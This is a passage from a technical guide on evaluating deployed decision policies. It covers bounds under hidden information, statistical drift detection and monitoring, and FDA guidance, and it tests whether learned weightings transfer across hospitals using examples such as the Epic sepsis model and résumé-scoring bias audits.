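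### What to report when the bounds are too wide

Rambachan and colleagues recommend reporting the bounds, using knowledge of the field to set limits on hidden information. An evaluator shouldn't replace a wide range with its midpoint, because nothing in the data makes the middle more likely than the ends. A confidence interval around a single estimate is also misleading, since it covers only chance variation. More records of the same kind would narrow the interval but not the bounds.

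The report should express the range in terms of the decision. Suppose the lender is considering a policy that would approve all 1,000 applicants instead of the officer's 550. The evaluator could report the following:

- **Result.** Compared with the officer's decisions, the policy could gain up to £27,400 or lose up to £66,500. The records do not settle which.
- **Assumption.** Refused applicants are between 1 and 2.5 times as likely to default as approved applicants with the same file. The evaluator should give the reason for choosing 2.5.
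- **Breakdown value.** The policy loses money compared with the officer if the factor is above 1.44, because the extra loans make a loss once more than 22.2% of them default.
- **Overlap.** The officer approved 55% of applicants with this file, so there is no shortage of recorded outcomes. The doubt comes from hidden information.
- **Evidence that would settle it.** Loans to 100 randomly chosen refused applicants would probably be enough. If 37 defaulted, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 46%, well above 22.2%.

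Until that evidence exists, the lender could use the policy only for files where the whole range favours it, and let the officer decide the rest. If the lender can't gather more evidence, it has to decide whether to risk a larger possible loss for a possible gain, and the evaluator should present this as a choice about risk rather than a finding about the policy.

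## How can drift be detected once a policy is in use?

An evaluation on past cases stays valid only while new cases resemble the old ones. Once a policy is in use, its owner can monitor four signals to detect drift.

| Signal | When it is available | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | The mix of cases has changed | Different outcomes for the same kinds of case |
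| Recommendations | At once | Cases have changed in ways that affect the policy | Errors that leave the rate of each recommendation the same |
| Human overrides | Within hours or days | Staff disagree with the policy more often | Errors that staff share or don't notice |
| Outcomes | Days to years later | The policy's error rate has changed | Errors on cases whose outcomes nobody records |

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

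A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single feature, such as income. At every income level, it compares the share of past applicants who earn less with the share of new applicants who do, and takes the largest gap. At the usual 5% significance level, the test detects a change only if this gap exceeds about 27 percentage points with 50 applicants in each sample, 6 points with 1,000 and 0.2 points with a million. The test can therefore miss a large change when the samples are small, and it will detect changes too small to matter when they are very large.

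Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once. It measures how similar each pair of cases is, adds the average similarity among old cases to the average among new cases, and subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new cases. The result is close to zero if the old and new cases have the same distribution.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new. The analyst mixes equal numbers of each, trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it should classify about half of the test cases correctly. If it gets 116 of 200 right, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is about 1.4%. The analyst can also examine the cases it most confidently classifies as new to see what has changed.

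Lenders often use the *population stability index* (PSI). They sort applicants into bands and calculate

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the shares of low-, medium- and high-risk applicants move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 40%. Then

PSI = (−0.2) × ln(0.6) + 0 + 0.2 × ln(2) = 0.102 + 0.139 = 0.24

One common rule treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change. Another sets the alarm threshold at 0.2. These thresholds are conventions, and the two rules differ on values between 0.2 and 0.25.

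The PSI also rises by chance. With ten bands and a large old sample, it averages about 9/n for n new cases even if nothing has changed. For 50 cases that is 0.18, close to an alarm level of 0.2. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 daily checks on census data without drift. At that alarm level, the PSI gave false alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 12 days with 150, and on none with 300. The KS test gave fewer than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. It also had the best balance of detection and false alarms when Singh shifted people's ages, while MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. The experiment covered one dataset and one shifted feature, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

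Even a perfectly measured index doesn't show whether the policy is doing worse. Suppose a policy misjudges 10% of applicants in every risk band. If the shares change as above, the PSI is 0.24 but the error rate is still 10%. If instead the shares stay the same but a recession raises the error rate to 40% in every band, the PSI is zero although the policy has become much worse. No test that uses only inputs can detect this kind of concept shift.

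*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) repeats an argument that lenders should ask whether a change is large enough to harm the scorecard's predictions, because tests on large samples will detect even tiny changes. It recommends a stricter threshold where an inaccurate scorecard would cost more. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but the lender still needs outcomes to find out whether the change did any harm.

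### Watching recommendations and overrides

A policy's outputs can be easier to monitor than its inputs, because they reflect the features that affect its decisions. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared detection methods on two sets of images altered in various ways. The best method overall applied KS tests to an image classifier's predicted probabilities. With 100 new images, it detected 47% of shifts, compared with 21% for a classifier trained to tell old images from new. With 10,000 new images, it detected 79% and the trained classifier 67%.

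They also found a shift in the original version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set, but this did not noticeably reduce accuracy. To check whether a shift is harmful, they suggest asking people to label the cases that look most typical of the new data, then measuring the model's accuracy on those. This needs far fewer labels than checking every case, but the labeled cases are unusual and don't form a representative sample.

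The best signal depends on what has changed. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) monitored language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news article. When the subject matter became unfamiliar, several detectors detected the change within about 20 decisions. But when only the frequency of each topic changed, detectors that tracked the model's confidence or the unfamiliarity of its inputs almost never detected it, because each article still looked normal on its own. A test that compared how often the model gave each answer with the usual frequency caught 95% to 99% of these shifts, after about 36 decisions. It also raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of streams without a shift, above the intended 5%.

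In medicine, a sudden change in the number of alerts a model issues can be the first sign of trouble. Many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. The University of Michigan's hospital turned the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

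The alert count alone couldn't show how much of the rise was error. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. A steady count wouldn't have shown that the model worked well, either. In a separate study of Michigan patients from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic, Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. A monitor that compared the model with its earlier performance at Michigan could have found no drift, because the model may have performed poorly there from the start.

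Override rates are also ambiguous. If doctors start rejecting 20% of a model's recommendations instead of 10%, the model may have become worse, the patients may have changed, or new staff may trust it less. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues shows that people can override an algorithm often and make results worse. A low rate may mean that staff defer to the system, like the screeners in Cowgill's hiring experiment, who agreed with the algorithm more often when they knew its choice. An organisation can reduce this problem by asking some staff to decide a random sample of cases before they see the recommendation.

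### Checking outcomes repeatedly

Outcomes are the only direct evidence of a policy's error rate, but checking them repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital runs a separate test on each day's cases at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Recalculating an ordinary confidence interval as cases accumulate causes the same problem, because each recalculation is another chance for a false alarm.

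Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks. It uses an upper confidence limit U for the error rate before launch and a lower limit L for the error rate in use. L comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that all hold at once with high probability. The test sounds an alarm when

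L > U + tolerance

Suppose a policy was wrong in 10% of 1,000 test cases, with an upper confidence limit of 12.5% on its error rate, and the hospital tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points. The alarm sounds once the lower confidence limit on the error rate in use passes 17.5%.

Because the test measures errors directly, it can avoid flagging harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred handwritten digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them within the image. Only moving the digits consistently harmed the classifier's performance, although it looked like the least serious change to a person.

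If the error rate can vary over time, this test tracks its average since launch, which can delay an alarm. Suppose the policy is wrong 10% of the time for the first 10,000 cases and 30% of the time after that. The average won't pass 17.5% until another 6,000 cases have come in. Starting a fresh test at every point avoids this dilution but guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms.

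*Conformal test martingales* treat monitoring as a bet that something has changed. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. Give each case a score for how unusual it is, such as the difference between the predicted and actual outcome.
2. Calculate p, the share of scores that are higher than the newest one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.
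3. Start with £1 and multiply it after each case by 1 + b(p − 0.5), where b is a bet chosen before seeing p.
4. Sound an alarm when the total reaches a chosen amount, such as £100.

If nothing has changed, the bets break even on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches £100 is at most 1%. If the policy predicts new cases unusually badly, p tends to be small, so a negative b makes money. For example, if b = −1 and p = 0.1 for every case, each case multiplies the total by 1.4, and the total passes £100 after 14 cases.

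On three datasets, the martingales of Prinster and colleagues detected harmful concept shifts after an average of 116 to 190 cases, while the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537 to 803. Both had a 1% limit on false alarms. A standard martingale is fast partly because it responds to any change in the scores, including an improvement. *WATCH* reduces unnecessary alarms by reweighting old cases to match the new mix of inputs, and sounds an alarm if the reweighting doesn't account for the change.

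Martingales can also become less sensitive over time. New scores join the pool that later ones are compared with, so the changed cases start to look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a version with a fixed pool. That version's bets lost money while nothing was changing, and it had to win this back after a shift. Its typical delay in detecting a shift was about nine times as long after 4,000 normal cases. The new method sets aside some money to start betting afresh at every point in time, and it detected shifts two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases. The paper also proves that some increase in delay is unavoidable for any method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The experiments monitored scores calculated from inputs, so they don't show that the method can distinguish harmful changes from harmless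 ones.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month and waits a year for each outcome will have made 12,000 loans before it has full results for the first month. It can get an earlier warning by comparing missed payments in the first three months of new loans with those in the first three months of older loans. Comparing only settled loans could overstate the default rate, as it may have done in the LendingClub data.

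Selective labels can hide drift completely. If a lender's policy starts refusing good applicants, the lender never sees whether they would have repaid, and the default rate among its borrowers may even fall. A faster statistical test won't recover those missing outcomes, so the lender needs other evidence, such as loans granted at random.

If an organisation can check a few cases, it can combine them with predicted labels for the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the policy's error rate in its simplest form as

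error according to predicted labels on unchecked cases + (true error − error according to predicted labels) on checked cases

Suppose a second model labels 10,000 cases, and by those labels the policy is wrong 8% of the time. On 200 cases that people checked, the policy is wrong 14% of the time, but only 9% by the second model's labels. Those labels understate the error rate by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 5% = 13%. Poor labels from the second model make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided the checked cases are representative of current cases. A lender therefore can't use only the outcomes of approved loans.

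Without any labels, an analyst might estimate accuracy from the policy's confidence. If the policy gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90%, the estimated accuracy is 90%. A variant sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate. Both methods miss a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the policy's confidence also stays the same. Saurabh Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that no method can estimate accuracy on new cases without some assumption about how they differ from old ones.

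A model's confidence can also be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. One small language model tested by Saeed and colleagues got only 27.6% of financial-news topics right, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 58 percentage points on average. If it was overconfident throughout, averaging its confidence would have given an estimated accuracy of about 86%. Further training and a correction to the probabilities reduced the gap to 11 points. Accuracy estimates made without labels may therefore be usable for small changes, but occasional checks against true labels are still necessary.

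### Splitting a fall in performance by cause

When performance falls, the organisation needs to know whether the policy is handling a larger share of difficult cases or making more errors on the same kinds of case. Suppose a lender's policy is wrong for 10% of salaried applicants and 25% of self-employed ones. If the share of self-employed applicants then rises from 20% to 50%, and the error rate for them rises to 35%, the two changes together raise the overall error rate from 13% to 22.5%.

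If p and q are a group's old and new shares, and e_old and e_new its old and new error rates, then

change in error = Σ (q − p) × e_old + Σ q × (e_new − e_old)

The first sum, 4.5 percentage points, is the part due to the changed mix. The second, 5 points, is the part due to changed outcomes. The lender could instead calculate the effect of the changed mix using the new error rates and the effect of changed outcomes using the old shares, which would give 7.5 and 2 points. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the group that grew is also the group whose error rate rose. The lender should report which split it used, or average the two.

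The split only works for groups that appear in both the old and new data, since a new group has no old error rate. In 2023, Tiffany Cai and colleagues proposed comparing performance on the kinds of case that are common in both datasets and counting the effect of unfamiliar cases separately. Missing information can also make the causes hard to tell apart, as in the earlier example of unrecorded job types.

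*WATCH* diagnoses the type of shift without measuring how much each type contributes. It runs one martingale on inputs alone and another on prediction errors after reweighting. If only the input martingale rises, the change in cases is mild enough for the reweighting to handle. If only the error martingale raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept shift. If both do, Prinster and colleagues diagnose an extreme covariate shift, but inputs and outcomes may also have changed together. *What Changed?* (2026) found such mixed changes at all five documented change points in a dataset of insect recordings made at different temperatures.

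### Which detectors work best?

No detector is best in all conditions. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) used 16 datasets to test ten detectors that monitor a model's errors. Gradual changes were generally harder to detect than sudden ones, and the choice of model changed the detectors' ranking. On one dataset, they combined detection delay, missed changes and time between false alarms into a single score. DDM, which compares the current error rate with the lowest so far, scored best of three detectors with one model (29.6) and worst with another (1.1).

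The ten detectors ran on their default settings, which can favour a detector whose defaults are more sensitive. *What Changed?* therefore also adjusted each detector until it gave no false alarms on data without drift. A betting test similar to those above kept its false-alarm rate at zero but took about 20% longer to detect drift. That delay may be worth accepting in a hospital where staff would otherwise start ignoring alarms.

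Methods designed for right-or-wrong answers can also fail on numerical forecasts. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecasts demand for computing power, using DDM or two other standard detectors to decide when to update the model worked no better than never updating it. Updating it at every fifth step, without any detector, worked about as well as the paper's own adaptive method. An organisation should compare a detector with a simple schedule before relying on it.

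### Abstaining and updating after an alarm

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on detectors covers how to tell whether a change has occurred but not what to do next. Retraining may not help, especially if the new labels are few or biased. A policy can instead leave uncertain cases to people.

The *SHIFT-JEV* procedure combines abstention with a test of each update. A separate model estimates the risk that the language model's decision is wrong, and the language model abstains if that risk is above a threshold. The researchers use labelled cases to find the highest threshold that keeps the error rate among its answers below a target. This gives a statistical guarantee for new cases similar to the labelled ones, but not for unfamiliar kinds.

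With a target of 10%, the full procedure answered 33% of shifted cases with a smaller language model and exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests. With a larger model, it answered 60% and exceeded the target in 6. A simpler version without the drift monitor did about as well, exceeding the target in 5 tests with the smaller model and 3 with the larger. With a target of 5%, the full procedure never exceeded the target, but only because it abstained on almost every case. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that every possible answer was wrong, the procedure still answered about 60% of the time with both models.

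In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed and colleagues update the language model by training it on labelled examples of the new kind, mixed with some old ones. They keep the new version only if it does significantly better on 80 held-out new cases and loses no more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on old ones. With the smaller model, this method gave a final accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative. It also correctly rejected an update when nothing had changed. Most of the improvement came from the training rather than from the test for accepting updates.

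An earlier version considered an update only when it detected a change in inputs or a drop in accuracy. It finished 4.6 points lower because it never trained on a set of customer requests where the model could have improved a lot, even though it hadn't become worse. So a drift alarm is not always the right trigger for an update.

The newer test was too strict with the larger model. It rejected an update that raised accuracy on the held-out financial news by 2.5 to 7.5 points, and the final model was 0.4 to 1.4 points less accurate than the alternatives. Eighty cases are too few to confirm such gains. For example, if an update corrects 8 errors and introduces 4, accuracy rises by 5 points, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good 19% of the time.

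### What the FDA asks manufacturers to do

In the US, manufacturers of software that qualifies as a medical device must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries the software may have caused or contributed to, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if they happened again. These reports can reveal a dangerous failure, but a gradual loss of accuracy may go unnoticed if nobody connects it to a particular patient's harm.

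Under guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes future changes to the software, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. This allows planned retraining, but not every possible response to drift.

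Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 goes further, recommending that manufacturers of AI devices plan how they will track performance after release and respond if it changes. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure these devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift. None of these documents sets a general alarm threshold or requires a particular statistical test, so manufacturers have to justify a method for each device.

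## How can evaluators test whether a learned weighting holds in new contexts?

Suppose an emergency department scores waiting patients on severity and waiting time, each from 0 to 10, and sees the patient with the highest total next. In its old records, the two numbers happened to be equal for every patient. A rule with weights (1, 1), which adds them, then gives every past patient the same score as a rule with weights (2, 0), which doubles severity and ignores waiting. The rules part ways only when two unusual patients arrive:

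| | Severity | Waiting | Score with (1, 1) | Score with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Patient B | 5 | 6 | 11 | 10 |

The (1, 1) rule picks B and the (2, 0) rule picks A. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the records perfectly, and the choice switches from B to A once the weight on severity passes 8/7. More records of the same kind would not narrow the range of possible weights.

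D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out cases but behave differently elsewhere. A good model is among those that fit the records, but nothing in the training favours it over the others, whereas with selective or proxy labels the model that fits the records best is itself wrong.

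Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

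### Deciding what should stay the same

A weight that changes between hospitals may still be correct. Suppose nobody at the first hospital checks on people in the waiting room, so every extra hour adds to the danger. At the second, a nurse reassesses everyone every 30 minutes, so an hour's wait is less dangerous and should count for less. But the first hospital may also give weight to waiting because serving people in order seems fair, and that reason applies equally at the second. Local evidence should therefore change a weight only to the extent that the weight reflects facts, and any part that reflects values should stay the same unless someone decides to change it.

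Dawes describes a case where separating the weights from the ratings settled a public dispute. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides argued about particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those aims: stopping a person from firing back, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three aims equally. The city council accepted a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them. Another city could reuse the experts' ratings, but it could reuse the weights only if it shared Denver's priorities.

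Evaluators should write down the intended behaviour before they run any tests, because otherwise they can explain away any result. Specific cases work better than general principles. The clinicians might agree that patient A goes before patient B, that the patient who has waited longer goes first if severity is equal, and that the time the laboratory processed a blood sample makes no difference. Evaluators should also list the weights that the new hospital may refit.

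### Recovering the weights from designed cases

*Policy capturing* means fitting a formula to someone's judgements, as Goldberg did with the psychologists. Dawes traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, who proposed using linear models to work out how corn judges reached their verdicts. With a learned policy, the evaluator can invent the cases so that the factors vary independently. *Conjoint designs* do this by offering choices between options that differ in several attributes.

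For the triage policy, four invented patients are enough to tell the two rules apart:

| Severity, waiting | 2, 2 | 2, 8 | 8, 2 | 8, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with (1, 1) | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Score with (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

The weight on severity is the third score minus the first, divided by 6. The fourth patient tests whether the factors add up. If they do, the fourth score equals the second plus the third minus the first. If it doesn't, severe illness and a long wait together change the score by a different amount than the sum of their separate effects.

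A policy's results are harder to interpret when it gives choices instead of scores. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) had 17 language models choose between products in over 80,000 trials. A higher customer rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points for 14 of the models, and by 5 points for 30 people who made 50 choices each.

The models may just be more consistent than people, so this doesn't prove that they give ratings more weight. Suppose two choosers both value the better rating at 0.2 units, and the products are otherwise equal to them. One whose decisions are noisy might pick the better-rated product 55% of the time, while the other, with a twentieth of the noise, would pick it 98% of the time. It is fairer to compare how much of one factor each chooser will trade for another, such as how much cheaper the lower-rated product must be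 before the choice switches.

The fitted formula also holds only for the range of cases tested. If the triage policy treats any severity above 8 as an automatic emergency, testing the four invented patients would not reveal it.

### Changing one factor at a time

A paired test copies a case, changes one factor and compares the two outputs. D'Amour and colleagues did this with 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They shifted the recorded time of day, and then also removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy fell by different amounts in different versions. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, so the predictions of a model that relied on the patient's condition should have changed little. Two versions that differed only in their random seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients.

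The timing of a test carries some medical information, so even a perfect model's predictions might have changed slightly. But a version trained without timestamps was just as accurate on ordinary held-out cases, so the developers could have removed this dependence on hospital routine with no apparent downside.

Random assignment can achieve on average what pairing achieves case by case. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They drew each candidate's education, experience and skills at random from real distributions, and added a random name that suggested a gender and race. Compared with white men who were otherwise similar, the scores differed as follows:

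| Candidates | Difference in score | Difference in chance of reaching 80 |
|---|---|---|
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

Changing one factor at a time is not enough when factors may interact. An evaluator who changed the race of male candidates and the gender of white candidates, but never both together, could only have estimated the score for Black women by adding the two effects. That estimate, 0.08 points below white men, would have been wrong.

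The same research group later extended the experiment to five models. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that all five favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. But in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found small advantages for non-white candidates as well as for women. They suspect the advantages come from developers' efforts to correct bias.

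In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found the opposite result on gender when they tested another kind of model, which searches for résumés that match a job description. According to the University of Washington, these models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. An employer therefore can't rely on an audit of somebody else's system, and should test its own model on the task it will be used for.

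Paired tests can mislead if changing one factor also changes another. A name, for example, may suggest age or social class as well as race. Paired tests also measure how much weight the policy gives a factor, and Cowgill's hiring experiment showed that this isn't enough to tell who gains when the policy replaces people.

### Separating factors that went together

Invented cases show what a policy does when severity and waiting time diverge, but not what it should do. To learn that from outcomes, the hospital needs real patients for whom they diverged. If the two factors have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight is

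1 / (1 − r²)

times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The hospital would need about 5 times as many patients for the same precision if r is 0.9, and 50 times as many if r is 0.99. If r is 1, no number is enough. It is much cheaper to look for the rare informative patients, such as people with mild symptoms who waited a long time.

D'Amour and colleagues found a real example in genetics. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so developers sort them into clusters and keep one variant from each to represent the rest. A variant that represents its cluster well in one population may do so poorly in another. The researchers built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. The models were about equally accurate for British people, but accuracy differed far more between models in the study's "non-British" group. The rank correlation between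 the models' performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

Developers can separate only the factors they think to separate, such as the coin and the end of the level where it always appeared. Passing one such test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. In the language tasks that D'Amour and colleagues studied, models that did well on one stress test often did no better than other models on a different one.

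### Retraining with different seeds

An evaluator can train the policy several times with different seeds, confirm that the copies do equally well on held-out cases, and run the previous tests on each. If some copies prioritize A and others prioritize B, the records do not determine how to weigh the two.

D'Amour and colleagues used this method on a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on these photographs than on the ordinary test set, even after allowing for the smaller sample. Two copies predicted probabilities with similar reliability on the familiar cameras but behaved differently on the new one.

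Agreement between copies is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Ridge regression, a common method that penalises the sum of squared weights, would produce the weights (1, 1) for the triage records every time, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². Every copy would put B first, although the records are equally consistent with putting A first. Evaluators should therefore also vary the penalty, the type of model and the set of features. Even then, any fault in the labels will affect every copy.

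Averaging the copies may not help either, since some of them may have learned the wrong thing. Choosing the copy that does best on the stress tests is more promising, but its score will tend to overstate its true performance (the optimiser's curse), so the evaluator then needs fresh stress tests.

### Equal weights as a benchmark

Dawes compared regression with formulas that put every predictor on the same scale and weighted them all equally, with only each predictor's sign chosen in advance. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome. The regression figures are for cases that were not used to fit the weights.

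| Outcome | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression beat equal weights only in the study with by far the most people per predictor. Dawes's rough guide is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights on new cases.

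Equal weights do so well because different sets of sensible weights often rank people in nearly the same order. But this depends on how the factors are related. If severity and waiting time vary by the same amount and have a correlation of r, the correlation between the scores from the (1, 1) and (2, 0) rules is

√((1 + r) / 2)

This is 0.97 when r is 0.9, 0.71 when r is 0, and 0.50 when r is −0.5. The choice between the rules would hardly matter at a hospital where the sickest patients also wait longest, but it would matter a great deal at one that sees them quickly, because severity and waiting time would then be negatively correlated. Dawes likewise limits the claim to predictors that aren't negatively correlated.

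Equal weights are therefore a useful benchmark for a policy used in a new place, since they can't contain accidental patterns from the old one. If the fitted policy doesn't beat them at the second hospital, its more precise weights add nothing there. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) offers a compromise, a form of regression that pulls the weights towards each other instead of towards zero, so that they differ only as far as the data justify.

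### Holding out whole sites, periods or groups

A developer with records from several hospitals can train on all but one hospital, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. The same method works for years or groups of patients. Unlike a random split, it can expose a pattern that exists only at some hospitals.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets for testing models on unfamiliar places, periods or groups. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, studied two of them, one of wildlife photographs and one of satellite images. On the wildlife photographs, performance on the validation data correlated only weakly with performance on the test data. The model that does best at one set of unfamiliar locations might therefore not do best at another.

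Irie and colleagues also found that minor changes to the training settings improved the standard models by a relatively large margin, mainly on the satellite images. Anyone who claims that a special method transfers better should first compare it with carefully tuned ordinary training.

The number of sites matters more here than the number of cases. A million records from two hospitals can give a precise result for each hospital, but they allow only one comparison between the two.

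### What happened when a sepsis model moved between hospitals

A Michigan study found the first version of Epic's sepsis model much less accurate than the company had reported. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes that version as a regression model with static coefficients, meaning it used the same weights everywhere. Its AUC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the right weight depends on how early each hospital's doctors prescribe them.

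Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had each retrained it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
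| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. But each site still needed its own cut-off. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

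Michigan's lower AUC may reflect its mix of cases rather than worse weights. Sepsis that begins in the emergency department seems to be easier to predict, and Michigan had the smallest share of such cases. Every site had retrained the model, so the study doesn't show how well a single set of weights transfers. It is better evidence for local retraining, although Wong and colleagues couldn't compare the results with those of an unadjusted model. Doctors also saw the alerts, which may have led them to order more of the tests and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis. But sepsis rates stayed close to their previous level, so a large effect is less likely.

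Each AUC in the table is precise to within about 0.01, but that precision is little help in predicting the AUC at a fifth health system. If we treat the four systems as a random sample, a rough 95% prediction interval for the fifth runs from 0.71 to a perfect 1.0, so a new hospital would have to run its own test of the model.

Many hospitals have been slow to adopt the new version. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used it, while more than 100 still used the old one. Smaller hospitals may also have too few records to retrain a model well. *Improving prediction models by incorporating external data with weights based on similarity* (2024) suggests adding records from elsewhere and giving more weight to those from similar groups. It also cites a finding that local data alone almost always work best when there are enough.

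### Running silently beside current practice

In a *silent trial*, the policy makes recommendations for current patients but staff don't see them. This tests the whole system, including the data feed, without affecting anyone's care.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In the silent trial, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney.

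The researchers first suspected the mix of patients, who were younger than before and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. But adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, as the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images raised the AUC to 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model with the new data included and tested it on a second group of patients, where the AUC was 0.91. They needed the second group because they had used the first to find the fault.

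There is no standard way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found wide variation in methods and measures. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends locking the model beforehand and checking for missing data, delays and patients unlike any in the training records.

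A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the recommendations. In another University of Washington study, 528 people choosing between job candidates showed little bias when they decided alone, but their choices mirrored the AI's bias after a biased AI made recommendations. The outcomes in a silent trial also reflect current treatment, so a policy that would send asthmatic patients home could still look accurate.

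### Running a randomised trial

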